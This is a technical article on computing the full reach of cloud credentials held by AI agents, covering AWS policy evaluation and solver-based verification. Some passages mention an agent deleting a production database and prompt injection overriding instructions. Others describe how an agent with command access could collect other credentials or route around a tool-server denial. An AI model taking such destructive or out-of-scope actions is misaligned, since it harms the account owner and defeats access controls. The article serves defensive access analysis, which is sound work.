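# Computing the effective reach of a credential from cloud access policies

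## Credentials, permissions and the difference between intended use and reach

A credential is a key, token or temporary session that a program uses to prove to a service which identity it is acting as. The credential's effective reach is everything a program holding it can do with it. Companies that rent storage and computing from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) write policies that determine which identities may do what in their account. Anyone who can read all of those policies can in principle work out a credential's reach before any program uses it. This takes some care because several policies can apply to one request, and a credential often gives access to other identities with their own permissions.

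Calculating a credential's effective reach has become more useful with artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. A reviewer can list the calls in an ordinary program by reading its source code. An agent's code shows which tools the model can use, but not which it will call or on what data, as AWS pointed out in its April 2026 guidance on agents' access to cloud resources. AWS tells administrators to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and to ask how far the damage would extend if it acted outside its intended use.

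### From request to decision

When an agent has to read a file in cloud storage, the software around the model sends the storage service a request signed with the agent's credential. *How IAM works*, AWS's introduction to its Identity and Access Management service (IAM), describes the standard parts of such a request. The action is what the caller asks to do, here reading, and the resource is what it asks to act on, here the file. The principal is the identity making the request, such as a user, a role or a service. IAM also considers circumstances such as the caller's network address, the time and any labels on the resource. It first authenticates the principal, using the credential to establish which identity is calling. It then compares all these details with the policies that apply and authorises or refuses the request.

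Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), used "principal" for the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. If an agent uses a developer's credential, the principal is the developer.

A policy is a list of statements that allow or deny actions on resources to principals, sometimes under conditions. An administrator can attach a policy to the principal (an identity-based policy) or to the resource (a resource-based policy). *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) reduces each AWS statement to an effect (allow or deny), principals, actions, resources and an optional condition. Actions and resources may contain an asterisk, which matches any run of characters. Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files as "objects" in containers called buckets.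 A statement about `sales-*` covers every bucket whose name begins with `sales-`, including any created later.

AWS denies every request unless a statement allows it, with a general exception for the root user, the login that comes with the account. A statement that denies a request overrides any number of statements that allow it, regardless of their order. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives an example in which one statement allows every IAM action whose name begins with Get or List, and another denies every IAM action whose name ends in Report. A request to look up a user (GetUser) succeeds. A request to create a policy fails because no statement allows it, which is an implicit deny. A request for GetOrganizationsAccessReport matches both statements, so it fails by explicit deny.

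Both requests fail, but the first would succeed if someone added a policy that allows it. The second will fail whatever permissions are added, as long as a policy statement explicitly denies it.

Some policies limit access without granting any. An organisation policy (in AWS, a service control policy or resource control policy) is a limit that a company sets above the account. A permissions boundary limits which of its granted permissions one identity can use, and a session policy does the same for one temporary session. Where one of these policies exists, it must also allow the request, so the principal can use only permissions that are both granted and allowed by every such policy, with some exceptions where a resource-based policy names the caller directly.

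### Roles and temporary sessions

A role is an identity with its own permissions that other principals or services can take on temporarily. It has no password or long-term key, according to AWS's *IAM roles*. A trust policy lists who may take on the role, and a permissions policy lists what the role may do. While using a role, a user has the role's permissions instead of their own and works with a temporary credential. Such credentials last from a few minutes to several hours and then stop working, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*.

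The expiry time limits how long a credential works, but not what it can do before then. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, a credential stays valid until it expires, but the provider evaluates its permissions each time it is used. If an administrator edits a role at noon, the edit also applies to sessions that began at eleven. A calculation of reach therefore describes the policies at one moment.

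An execution role is the role that hosted code runs as. Lambda, AWS's service for running small pieces of code called functions, takes on a function's execution role automatically whenever someone invokes the function, as AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role* describes. The function then acts with the role's permissions, which may be wider than the caller's, even if the caller doesn't hold the role's credential.

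On AgentCore, its platform for hosted agents, AWS applies the execution role's permissions to everything an agent does. Giving the agent a narrower credential for one task takes extra code. An agent on a developer's own machine usually uses the developer's credential, which can include administrator rights granted on the assumption that a person would use them with some judgement.

### Why a service cannot check what was meant

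When the storage service receives a request, IAM compares the principal, action, resource and some context with the policies. These details do not include the purpose of the request, such as a manager having asked for last month's figures. A read that the task needs and the same read made by mistake are therefore identical requests, and the service either allows both or denies both.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a valid token establishes which agent is calling, but not whether the person who set the task delegated this particular action. Policy conditions narrow this gap somewhat. The tool servers that AWS runs for agents mark every request they pass on, so an administrator can deny an agent actions that the same credential allows its human owner to take. The mark shows that the call came through an agent's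 tools, but not why the agent made it.

People also write policies that don't match their intentions. Backes and colleagues give the example of a policy for a university course's bucket, which lets everybody read everything except that students may not read the exam answers. Its author had students and teaching assistants in mind, but a service that enforces the policy correctly will let any outsider read the exam, the class roster and the answers.

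Instructions to an agent can change what it is likely to try, but they do not change what its credential can reach. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that a language model can be told to respect a boundary but cannot reliably enforce it, and that hostile text in the model's input can override the instruction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reaches the same view of prompt warnings, starting from a practitioner's own account of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds with a credential that also gave access to the backups.

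### Intended use, effective permissions and full reach

Intended use is the set of requests the task needs, written down so that someone can compare it with the reach. Effective permissions are the requests a principal can make successfully as itself under all applicable policies. Full reach is the effective permissions plus everything the principal can obtain by using them to act through other identities or change those identities.

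Call these sets *I*, *E* and *F*. By definition, *F* contains *E*, but *E* may not contain *I*. Anything in *I* but missing from *E* is work the agent cannot do, and attempting it causes access errors. Overprivilege is whatever is in *E* but not in *I*, meaning permissions held beyond the intended use. The part of *F* outside *E* is the easiest to overlook, because nobody can find it by evaluating only the principal's own requests.

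Overprivilege depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on limiting the add-on skills that agents load, observes that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. It builds on Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which says that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. Organisations mostly set permissions per role instead, because nobody could reset a person's access for every task, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Convenience widens the roles further. AWS's list of common faults includes broad wildcards and permissions that someone adds after an access error and never removes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, which found that identities used 1% of the permissions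 they held.

The difference between *E* and *F* predates cloud roles. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro separate permission, which covers what a program may do to objects it can access directly, from authority, which also covers effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, as the system's rules allow, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Miller and Shapiro add that it is unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Least authority is the safer reading for an agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents that cannot open sensitive data but can approve somebody else's access to it, and chains of permissions in which each link looks harmless when reviewed on its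 own.

Whether Bob ever sees the file depends on what Alice does, not on permissions alone. Miller and Shapiro note that a cautious analysis of who might gain a permission returns either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Full reach is cautious in this way. If the calculation has missed nothing, no effect outside the full reach can come about through the credential under the present policies, while an effect inside it may or may not. Miller and Shapiro object that this style of analysis treats every program as hostile and so ignores the ones that enforce restrictions of their own. An analyst who accounts for how those programs behave can sometimes draw a tighter limit.

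### An invented account

In a small invented example, a company's cloud account has an agent that writes sales reports. The agent runs as the role `report-agent`, and its credential is a temporary session of that role. It should read the bucket `sales-orders` and write to the bucket `sales-reports`. Two other buckets also have names that begin with `sales-`.

| Bucket | Objects | Intended use by `report-agent` |
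|---|---|---|
| `sales-orders` | 90,000 | read |
| `sales-reports` | 12,000 | write |
| `sales-payroll` | 3,000 | none |
| `sales-archive` | 480,000 | none |

These policies are in force:

- The policy on `report-agent` allows reading and writing in every bucket named `sales-*`. It denies everything in `sales-payroll`. It also allows updating and invoking one function, `report-export`.
- `report-export` runs as `export-role`. The policy on that role allows reading, writing and deleting in all `sales-*` buckets, and its trust policy names the Lambda service, as AWS requires of an execution role.
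- An organisation policy denies writing and deleting in `sales-archive` and lets everything else pass. It is a service control policy, a type that AWS (2025) applies to the principals of the account, so both roles come under it.

Updating a function here means replacing its code, and invoking it means running it. Writing covers creating an object and replacing an existing one of the same name, while deleting is a separate action. Everything is in one account, with no bucket policies, permissions boundaries or session policies. Object versioning, the S3 option that keeps earlier copies, is off, so S3 keeps no copy of an object that a program overwrites or deletes.

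Several questions about this account have definite answers. Which requests can `report-agent` make as itself, and can any of them read `sales-payroll` directly? How many objects can it read, overwrite or delete? Do the denials on `sales-payroll` and `sales-archive` still hold once `report-export` is included? How much of the reach does the reporting task need? What is the most that one action could destroy, and which policy changes would reduce that amount while still allowing the reports to be written?

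The work proceeds in this order:

1. Collect every policy that applies, including those set above the account.
2. Decide single requests by combining the policies.
3. Prove statements about all possible requests, with a solver that searches for any request that would break them.
4. List the resources within reach and count them.
5. Follow the access that the credential can gain through other identities, deciding and listing again for each identity it reaches.
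6. Compare the result with the intended use.
7. Bound the worst that one action can do.
8. Narrow the credential if that is too much, and repeat the calculation on the edited policies before the agent starts.

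## Collecting the policies and deciding a single request

Collecting the right policies requires knowing which identity the agent uses, and this is easy to get wrong. An agent's code often calls AWS through a software development kit (SDK) without naming a credential. The SDK is a library that looks in several places and uses the first valid credential it finds. AWS calls this search the credential provider chain. It usually covers keys in environment variables, settings files on the machine, sign-in through an outside identity provider, and local services that supply credentials to containers and virtual machines.

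AWS SDKs search for credentials in different orders. The SDK for PHP checks environment variables first, whereas the SDK for Java starts with Java system properties, which are settings of the running Java program. Two programs on one machine can therefore act as different identities.

On EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, an administrator can give a role to a whole machine. Programs on the machine then get temporary keys for that role from the instance metadata service. According to AWS, an SDK uses this service only if it has no other valid credentials. Suppose a developer puts her own key in an environment variable on the agent's server to fix a fault, and forgets to remove it. The agent now acts as the developer. If an administrator gave the machine a narrow role and analyses only that role's policies, the analysis will miss what the agent can do with the developer's key.

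The command `get-caller-identity` shows which identity a credential belongs to. The setup instructions for Cloud Copilot's *iam-collect*, a program that downloads access policies, suggest it as a check that credentials are in place. For an agent, the check has to run inside the agent's process and through the SDK the agent uses, because in an administrator's terminal it would return the administrator's identity.

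### Several credentials at once

An agent that can run commands isn't limited to the credential its SDK selects. It can read environment variables and files, query the metadata service, and sign requests with any credentials it finds. AWS's instructions show that one web request on an EC2 machine returns the role's temporary keys. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in a hosted agent's virtual machine can get the execution role's credentials in the same way. An environment variable can stop the SDK from contacting the EC2 metadata service, but the agent can still send the request without the SDK.

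AgentCore customers can also run several agents on one EC2 machine. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, AgentCore does not separate the agents' credentials there, so each agent's code can read the credentials of all the others. If a reporting agent shares a machine with an agent that manages databases, the reporting agent can use that agent's credentials to manage databases too.

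Every EC2 machine also holds a credential for its "instance identity role", which identifies the machine to certain AWS services. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* states that no identity or resource policy applies to this role. The role's reach depends on what those services accept from it, which an analyst cannot learn by collecting identity and resource policies.

If the agent's process can obtain credentials *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, its effective permissions are exactly the union *E*(*c*₁) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*c*ₙ), because the agent signs each request with one credential. A policy that denies something to one of these identities does not restrict the others. The agent's full reach can be larger than the union of the credentials' separate full reaches, because one credential may be able to change an identity that only another can use.

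In the invented account, the agent's process can obtain only one credential, the temporary session of `report-agent`.

### Which policies to collect

Once the identities are known, the analyst needs every policy that could affect their requests. The following table covers the main types in AWS.

| Policy | Where an administrator attaches it | Can it grant access? | Result if the collector misses it |
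|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | User, group or role | Yes | Reach too small, or too large if the policy contains denials |
| Resource-based policy | Bucket, queue, function or other resource | Yes | The same |
| Role trust policy | Role | Yes, to take on the role | Unclear who can use the role |
| Key policy | Encryption key | Yes, to use the key | Unclear who can read the encrypted data |
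| Resource share | Resource used by several accounts | Yes | Access between accounts missing |
| Permissions boundary | User or role | No | Reach too large |
| Session policy | One temporary session, at its creation | No | Reach too large |
| Service control policy | Organisation, unit or account, for the principals in it | No | Reach too large |
| Resource control policy | Organisation, unit or account, for the resources in it | No | Reach too large |
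| Endpoint policy | Private network connection to a service | No | Reach through that connection too large |

Missing a grant is worse than missing a limit. A missing limit makes the calculated reach too large, so someone may worry about access the agent does not have, while a missing grant makes it too small, so a statement such as "the agent cannot read this bucket" may be false. If the collector cannot read a limit, the analyst can assume that it blocks nothing and still get a sound result, but access to a bucket whose policy the collector cannot read has to be treated as unknown. Assuming that limits block nothing may also lead the analyst to believe that the agent can do work that AWS will refuse.

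Organisation policies are often the hardest to read. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* tells users to ask the organisation's administrator whether such a policy is blocking a request. A program supplies a session policy when it asks for a temporary credential, so the analyst has to look for the policy in the code that starts the session. Service control policies do not affect the organisation's management account, as Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* points out, so an agent running there has one fewer limit.

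Cloud Copilot recommends collecting policies from the live account, because configuration code shows only what someone intended to deploy. Its collector downloads data on more than forty kinds of resource, including encryption keys, endpoints, shares and organisation policies. The list for version 0.1.162 does not include AgentCore's agent runtimes, although these can also have resource-based policies.

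The collector also needs permission to read what it collects. AWS lists separate read permissions for different resource types, such as `s3:GetBucketPolicy` for buckets. If a collector lacks that permission and records "no policy" instead of "could not read", the analysis will miss grants and give no warning.

### A request within one account

AWS documents the order in which it evaluates a request when the principal and the resource belong to the same account:

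1. AWS looks through all applicable policies for a statement that denies the request. A single match settles the matter.
2. Any resource control policies must allow the request. AWS attaches one that allows everything and that nobody can detach, so in practice these policies restrict access only by explicit denial.
3. Any service control policies must allow it.
4. AWS checks the resource-based policy. A grant here can be sufficient on its own, depending on whom it names.
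5. AWS checks the principal's identity-based policies. If neither these nor the resource-based policy allows the request, AWS refuses it.
6. If the principal has a permissions boundary, the boundary must allow the request.
7. If the session has a session policy, that must allow it too.

For a role's temporary session and most kinds of resource, these steps amount to one expression:

`allowed = no_deny AND rcp AND scp AND (direct OR ((resource OR identity) AND boundary AND session))`

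Here `rcp` and `scp` mean that the resource control and service control policies allow the request. `identity` is a grant in the role's own policies, `resource` is a grant to the role in the resource's policy, and `direct` is a grant to the session itself in that policy. A missing boundary or session policy counts as allowing everything.

The `resource OR identity` part means that a grant in either the resource's policy or the identity's policy is enough, as AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) confirms. An analyst who reads only the role's policies will therefore miss any bucket whose own policy grants the role access. Trust policies and key policies are exceptions because they must themselves allow the principal.

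The `direct` part is easier to miss. If a bucket policy names the agent's session, a boundary or session policy doesn't block the request just by omitting the bucket. The same is true if the bucket policy names everyone and uses a condition to select the role. An administrator who relies on a boundary to keep an agent out of a bucket needs an explicit denial to be sure.

Since September 2025, allow statements in service control policies can name individual resources and include conditions (AWS, 2025). An evaluator that checks only the actions in those statements can now overstate what they allow.

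One operation can involve several decisions. To invoke an agent on AgentCore, a caller needs permission for both the agent runtime and its endpoint. Reading an encrypted object can require permission to use the key as well as to read the object.

### The invented account, request by request

Only the policy on `report-agent` and the service control policy affect the agent's requests in the invented account, which has only the default resource control policy.

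| Request by `report-agent` | Policy on the role | Organisation policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to `sales-orders` | allows | allows | allowed |
| Write to `sales-reports` | allows | allows | allowed |
| Write to `sales-payroll` | denies | allows | explicit deny |
| Write to `sales-archive` | allows | denies | explicit deny |
| Read from `sales-archive` | allows | allows | allowed |
| Delete from `sales-orders` | no matching statement | allows | implicit deny |

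These statements treat all objects in a bucket alike, so each decision holds for the whole bucket. Under the role's own policy alone, the agent could overwrite everything in `sales-orders`, `sales-reports` and `sales-archive`:

90,000 + 12,000 + 480,000 = 582,000 objects

The organisation policy removes `sales-archive` from this total and leaves 102,000. An analyst who could not read the organisation policy would report 582,000, which is 480,000 too high but still a valid upper limit. The policy does not affect reading, so the archive remains readable.

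By the same steps, AWS allows `report-agent` to update and invoke the function `report-export`. The function's own permissions depend on the policies of `export-role`, which AWS does not evaluate in these decisions.

### A request to another account

When the principal and the resource belong to different accounts, AWS evaluates the request in each account and allows it only if both evaluations do, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. In AWS's example, a role's policy allows every object action in another account's bucket. The bucket policy allows the role to read and write objects but not delete them, so the role cannot delete them. If the role and the bucket were in the same account, these two policies would permit deletion, because the role's policy would be enough.

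A bucket policy can also grant access to a whole account. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect with an example in which a role named Ace in account 111 requests read access to the bucket Photo in account 222.

| Policy on the bucket | Policy on Ace | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allows account 111 to read | None | Denied |
| None | Allows reading from Photo | Denied |
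| Allows account 111 to read | Allows reading from Photo | Allowed |

AWS allows the request when both policies grant access, even though the bucket policy doesn't mention Ace. The bucket's owner grants access to account 111 and lets that account's administrator choose who may use it. The administrator does this by attaching a policy to Ace.

Because of this delegation, we cannot decide a request by checking separately whether each policy allows Ace and then combining the results. If Ace has a policy and the bucket does not, the check succeeds for Ace and fails for the bucket. Adding a bucket policy that admits account 111 does not change either result, because that policy does not name Ace. But AWS refuses the request without the bucket policy and allows it with the policy, so no rule for combining the two results can be right in both cases.

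Barnett and colleagues give a simplified algorithm that evaluates the bucket policy twice, once with Ace as the caller and once with account 111, and evaluates Ace's own policy once. If any of the three evaluations finds an explicit denial, the request fails. Otherwise it succeeds if Ace's policy allows it and the bucket policy allows either Ace or the account. This version omits boundaries, session policies, organisation policies and the further step of delegation from a role to its temporary session, all of which a calculation for a real agent needs.

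AWS's documentation did not describe the rules completely. Barnett and colleagues built a full model of the rules for a solver, then compared it with the production engine and a program written from the public documentation. Their roughly 1,500 test cases covered the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes, where each policy could allow, explicitly deny or not match the request. The model and the engine agreed every time, but the program based on the documentation got two unusual situations wrong. One involved permissions boundaries together with a resource policy that denies everyone except the principals it names. AWS has since corrected the documentation, but other evaluators written from published descriptions could have similar gaps.

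### Simulators and offline evaluators

Few people need to do this evaluation by hand, because AWS's policy simulator can do it. The user picks an identity, some actions and resources, and values for conditions such as the network address. The simulator then returns a decision for each combination of action and resource without sending a real request. The user can also leave out a policy to see what would change. *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features* (Akaike, 2026) tests this feature on a role with a narrow read policy and a second policy allowing everything in S3. With the second policy left out, the simulator still allowed the required read.

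An update on 30 July 2026 added proper evaluation of conditions in service control policies, but several gaps remain:

- The simulator ignores resource control policies. Its results can also differ from real decisions where endpoint policies are involved, where one role takes on another, or where a resource has several policies, according to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*.
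- If a policy condition needs a value that the user has not supplied, the simulator returns an implicit deny. AWS's *How to simulate policies* adds that it does not list missing values that only a service control policy uses. A user can therefore get a false "denied" without learning why.
- The simulated caller can be a user, group or role but not a role's temporary session, according to AWS's *simulate-principal-policy*. Hosted agents normally use such sessions, so the simulator cannot test a bucket policy that names one.
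- In the web console, the simulator treats a bucket in another account as if it were in the caller's own account. Akaike found that it can then allow a request that AWS would refuse. The command-line version avoids this if the user supplies the bucket's owner and policy.

AWS also states in its documentation that the simulator does not support resource-based policies for roles. But when Akaike ran a cross-account simulation with two roles, the simulator returned separate, correct decisions for the role's policy and the bucket policy. Given this conflict, AWS's general advice to check simulated results in the live environment matters most for roles.

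Offline evaluators work on downloaded copies of the policies. Cloud Copilot's *iam-lens* uses data from the company's collector. It can decide a single request, list the principals that can perform an action on a resource, or combine the policies that apply to a principal into one that describes everything it can do. It covers resource control policies, which AWS's simulator does not. To include organisation policies, the user has to download data from the management account or another account with permission to read them.

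As of version 0.1.102, the evaluation engine beneath it, Cloud Copilot's *IAM Simulate*, lists session policies and anonymous requests as features still to come. If a session policy narrows an agent's access, the engine will report more access than the agent has. Anonymous requests matter because an agent can always send an unsigned request, and some buckets are open to the public.

Commercial products also vary in which policy types they support. Plerion, which sells a tool for analysing cloud permissions, lists support for identity-based policies and boundaries but not for resource-based, service control or endpoint policies. An analysis that omits those policies can overstate a credential's access to one bucket and understate its access to another.

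### Why testing is not enough

A single allowed request proves that an agent has some access, but testing cannot prove that the agent lacks access, because there are too many requests to try. AWS says that one of its managed tool servers for agents can call more than 15,000 different operations. Many of these accept any resource name, including names of resources that do not exist yet, and the decision to allow a request may also depend on the time or the network address.

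A test can also miss access because the tester assumed the wrong route. AWS describes a policy that denies S3 deletions requested through one of its managed tool servers. A simulation of such a request returns "denied". If the agent can also run commands, it can send the deletion directly to S3, where that denial does not apply. The request then succeeds if another policy allows it and nothing else blocks it.

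The invented account could contain a similar mistake. Suppose the denial on `sales-payroll` covered only objects whose names end in `.csv`. A tester who tried to read `march.csv` would be refused and might conclude the payroll data was safe, while `march.xlsx` remained readable. More tests might uncover this mistake, but only an analysis of the policies can confirm that the denial covers every possible object name.

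## Proving statements about every possible request

An analyst can check a denial against every object name at once by treating the name as an unknown and searching for a value that the denial doesn't block. A program called a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can do this search. It takes a logical formula about strings, numbers and similar values, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

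AWS gives an arithmetic example. To test the claim that x + y is always greater than x − y, a solver looks for values that break it and quickly finds x = 5 and y = −1. If the claim covers only positive values of y, the solver proves that no values break it. For an access policy, the unknowns are the parts of a request: the principal, the action, the resource, and circumstances such as the network address.

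AWS built a tool called Zelkova to do this for its own policy language. When Backes and colleagues described it in 2018, AWS services were already running it from a few million to tens of millions of times a day. S3, for example, used it to show customers which of their buckets were open to the public.

### Turning a policy into a formula

Zelkova describes a request with three main variables: *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource. A statement matches the request if each variable fits one of the values listed in the statement and all the statement's conditions hold. The policy allows the request if at least one allow statement matches and no deny statement does:

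```
matches(S) = (p fits a principal listed in S)
         AND (a fits an action listed in S)
         AND (r fits a resource listed in S)
         AND (every condition in S holds)

policy = (matches(A1) OR matches(A2) OR ...)
         AND NOT (matches(D1) OR matches(D2) OR ...)
```

A1, A2 and so on are the allow statements, and D1, D2 and so on are the deny statements. The finished formula is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

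For example, Backes and colleagues compare the policy on the university course's bucket, `cs240`, with a narrower one. The bucket's policy, *Y*, denies only students access to the exam answers. The narrower policy, *X*, lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. In S3, the action for reading an object is `getObject`.

```
X = (a = getObject AND p = students AND r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
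    OR (a = getObject AND p = tas AND
        (r = cs240/Exam.pdf OR r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

Y = (a = getObject AND r matches cs240/*)
    AND NOT (a = getObject AND p = students AND r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

To check whether *Y* allows everything that *X* allows, the solver searches for a request that makes *X* true and *Y* false. *X* is true for only three requests: students reading the exam, assistants reading the exam, and assistants reading the answers. All three are reads inside `cs240`, so the first part of *Y* holds, and the denial doesn't match any of them. The solver therefore finds no such request, which proves that *X* implies *Y*.

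The solver then searches for a request that makes *Y* true and *X* false. This time there are many. For example, *Y* lets a student read `ClassRoster.pdf` and somebody with no connection to the university read `Answer.pdf`, while *X* allows neither. *Y* is therefore strictly more permissive than *X*. If both searches had failed, the policies would be equivalent. If both had succeeded, each policy would allow something the other does not, and Zelkova would report them as incomparable.

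### Writing a rule as a policy

An administrator can also use policy comparison to check a rule, by writing the rule as a policy. Backes and colleagues give the example of a university that wants to allow reads only from its own private network. The administrator writes a bounding policy with two statements. One allows reads from that network, and the other allows all non-read actions from anywhere.

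Nobody attaches the bounding policy to anything, so its broad second statement grants no access. That statement only keeps unrelated actions out of the comparison. If the course policy allows a request that the bounding policy does not, the request must be a read from outside the network, which the rule forbids.

A bounding policy can also set the minimum permissions that another policy must grant. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat detection service, uses Zelkova to check that a new customer's policy includes the permissions the service needs.

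One comparison may not be enough to show that a role has no access. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe a checker that the software company Stedi built for itself on Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver. Stedi wanted to prove that its staff could not access customers' data. For each role, its checker runs two searches on a list of sensitive requests:

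- Is there a request on the list that the role cannot make? If not, the role can do everything on the list.
- Is there a request on the list that the role can make? If not, the role can do nothing on the list.

In one test, the list covered reading and writing any object in S3. Stedi expected three roles to have full access and all other roles to have none. The checker found one more role that could read every object but write none. The first search alone would have grouped this role with those lacking full access, without showing that it could read everything.

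Stedi's checker ignores conditions and resource-based policies. Ignoring conditions makes both allow and deny statements look wider than they are. In an analysis of reach, this is harmless for allow statements, but for deny statements it can hide real access. The checker also misses grants in a bucket's own policy.

### Wildcards, addresses and missing values

Real policies contain patterns as well as exact names, so Zelkova has to express the patterns as constraints that a solver can handle. The pattern `sales-*` becomes the constraint that the string starts with `sales-`. The pattern `cs2*/*Exam` becomes three constraints: the string starts with `cs2`, contains a slash and ends with `Exam`.

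This method can wrongly accept a string when the pieces overlap. For example, `abc` starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc` because the same *b* would have to count twice. Zelkova adds a constraint to exclude `abc`.

The method fails for patterns with more than two asterisks. For `a*b*c*d`, the constraints would require a string to start with `a`, contain `b`, contain `c` and end with `d`. The string `acbd` meets all four, but its `b` and `c` are in the wrong order. Zelkova handles such patterns with regular expressions, a standard notation that can describe the order of the pieces. It also uses them for the question mark, which stands for exactly one character in AWS policies.

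Zelkova represents a network address as a bit vector, which is a row of bits of fixed length. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and a policy can specify a range of addresses by fixing some number of leading bits. For example, `11.22.33.0/24` fixes the first 24. To test whether an address is in that range, the formula sets the address's last eight bits to zero and compares the result with `11.22.33.0`. This encoding lets a solver prove that a condition requiring an address in `11.22.33.0/24` is at least as strict as one requiring an address in `11.22.0.0/16`.

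A request may lack the value that a condition tests. For example, a request that doesn't come through a private network has no private network identifier. Zelkova therefore uses two variables for each such value, one for whether it exists in the request and one for the value itself. An ordinary condition requires the value to exist and to be correct.

Some condition operators are more lenient. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, which programs use to pass messages to each other. Both policies let anyone send a message if the source is `mytopic`. The first uses an ordinary comparison, while the second adds the prefix `ForAllValues`:

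```
ordinary:      exists AND source = mytopic
ForAllValues:  (NOT exists) OR source = mytopic
```

If a request has no source value, the ordinary condition is false and the `ForAllValues` condition is true. The second policy therefore lets anyone send messages to the queue by making a request without a source. Zelkova marks the first policy as closed and the second as open. A reviewer could easily approve both, because each has a condition naming one trusted source.

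Any agent that can send the queue a request can reach it, even if nothing attached to the agent's role mentions queues. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* now warns against using `ForAllValues` carelessly in allow statements and says to add a second condition requiring the value to be present. This adds `exists AND` to the front of the formula, which makes the two versions equivalent.

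### How hard the search is

Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known method solves them quickly in every case.

The difficulty comes from combining patterns. To test a string against one pattern, a program can read the string character by character and track how much of the pattern it has matched. To find a string that fits some patterns and avoids others, it has to track its position in all of them at once. Ten patterns with ten positions each produce up to ten billion combinations.

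Most real policies are much easier than this. Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on one million randomly chosen questions, and it finished 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formula.

Zelkova reaches this speed partly by running several solvers in parallel and using the first answer. In 2018 it used Z3, another general solver called CVC4, and Z3Automata, AWS's own extension of Z3 for regular expressions. Backes and colleagues counted which one finished first on two samples of a million checks each:

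| Outcome of the search | Z3 first | CVC4 first | Z3Automata first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such request exists | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| A request exists | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

Z3Automata is rarely the first solver to finish, but when it is, the other two often never finish. For example, Backes and colleagues report that both general solvers failed to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because any string that matches the first pattern also matches the second.

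Researchers outside AWS ran into the same unpredictability. *CloudSec* (Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy checker that can use either Z3 or cvc5, the successor to CVC4. Z3 hung when trying to prove that a policy for paths starting with `/sys1` is no more permissive than one for paths starting with `/`, but cvc5 proved it. On another small pair of policies, cvc5 hung and Z3 succeeded.

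Stubbs and colleagues used the checker on Tapis, a computing platform for scientists. They loaded more than 3,000 permissions from one project and proved that only users with a certain administrator role could read or write files in a protected directory. Tapis itself could check whether one user had access to one file, but could not analyze all the permissions together. They needed both solvers because each failed to find some of the proofs.

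Stedi's checker uses only Z3 and has a longer tail of slow cases. On a thousand randomly generated policies, it finished 90% of checks in under 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds. Jeon and colleagues had also seen cases that took a minute or more.

If no solver finishes in time, or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot translate, Zelkova returns "unknown", and whoever uses the result must decide how to treat it. A calculation of reach should count "unknown" as possible access. S3's check for public buckets likewise treats a bucket as public if the solvers run out of time. As a result, S3 may block people who should have access, even though nobody has changed the policy.

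### What makes the answer reliable

Backes and colleagues describe their method as sound, which here means it misses no access the policies allow. Soundness depends on considering every possible value. An earlier tool for another policy language searched only within fixed limits, and Backes and colleagues point out that this makes an analysis unsound. For example, a checker that considers only object names of up to twenty characters can miss a gap that affects longer names.

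When a solver finds a request that breaks a rule, an administrator can check the result by evaluating that one request to see whether AWS would allow it. A report that no such request exists is harder to check. The administrator has to trust the solver unless it also produces a proof that another program can verify.

A solver may also find a request that nobody could make. Unless the formula includes AWS's naming rules, the solver can return a bucket name that AWS would reject. It may also return a network address that the agent cannot use. These false alarms take time to check, but they don't make the analysis unsound. An analyst can remove them by adding constraints, as long as each constraint is true. If the analyst assumes that the agent always calls from the office network, the proof won't cover any requests it makes from elsewhere.

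### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, while AWS usually decides a request by combining several. Running Zelkova on each policy and combining the results can fail, even within one account. Suppose a role's policy allows reading only from the office network, and its permissions boundary allows reading only from a data centre with different addresses. Zelkova would find that each policy allows some reads, but no single read satisfies both, so the role cannot read anything.

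An analyst can avoid this mistake by combining the formulas before running the solver, so that both policies must allow the same request. Cross-account access needs one more step, because a bucket policy may allow a whole account without naming the role that makes the request.

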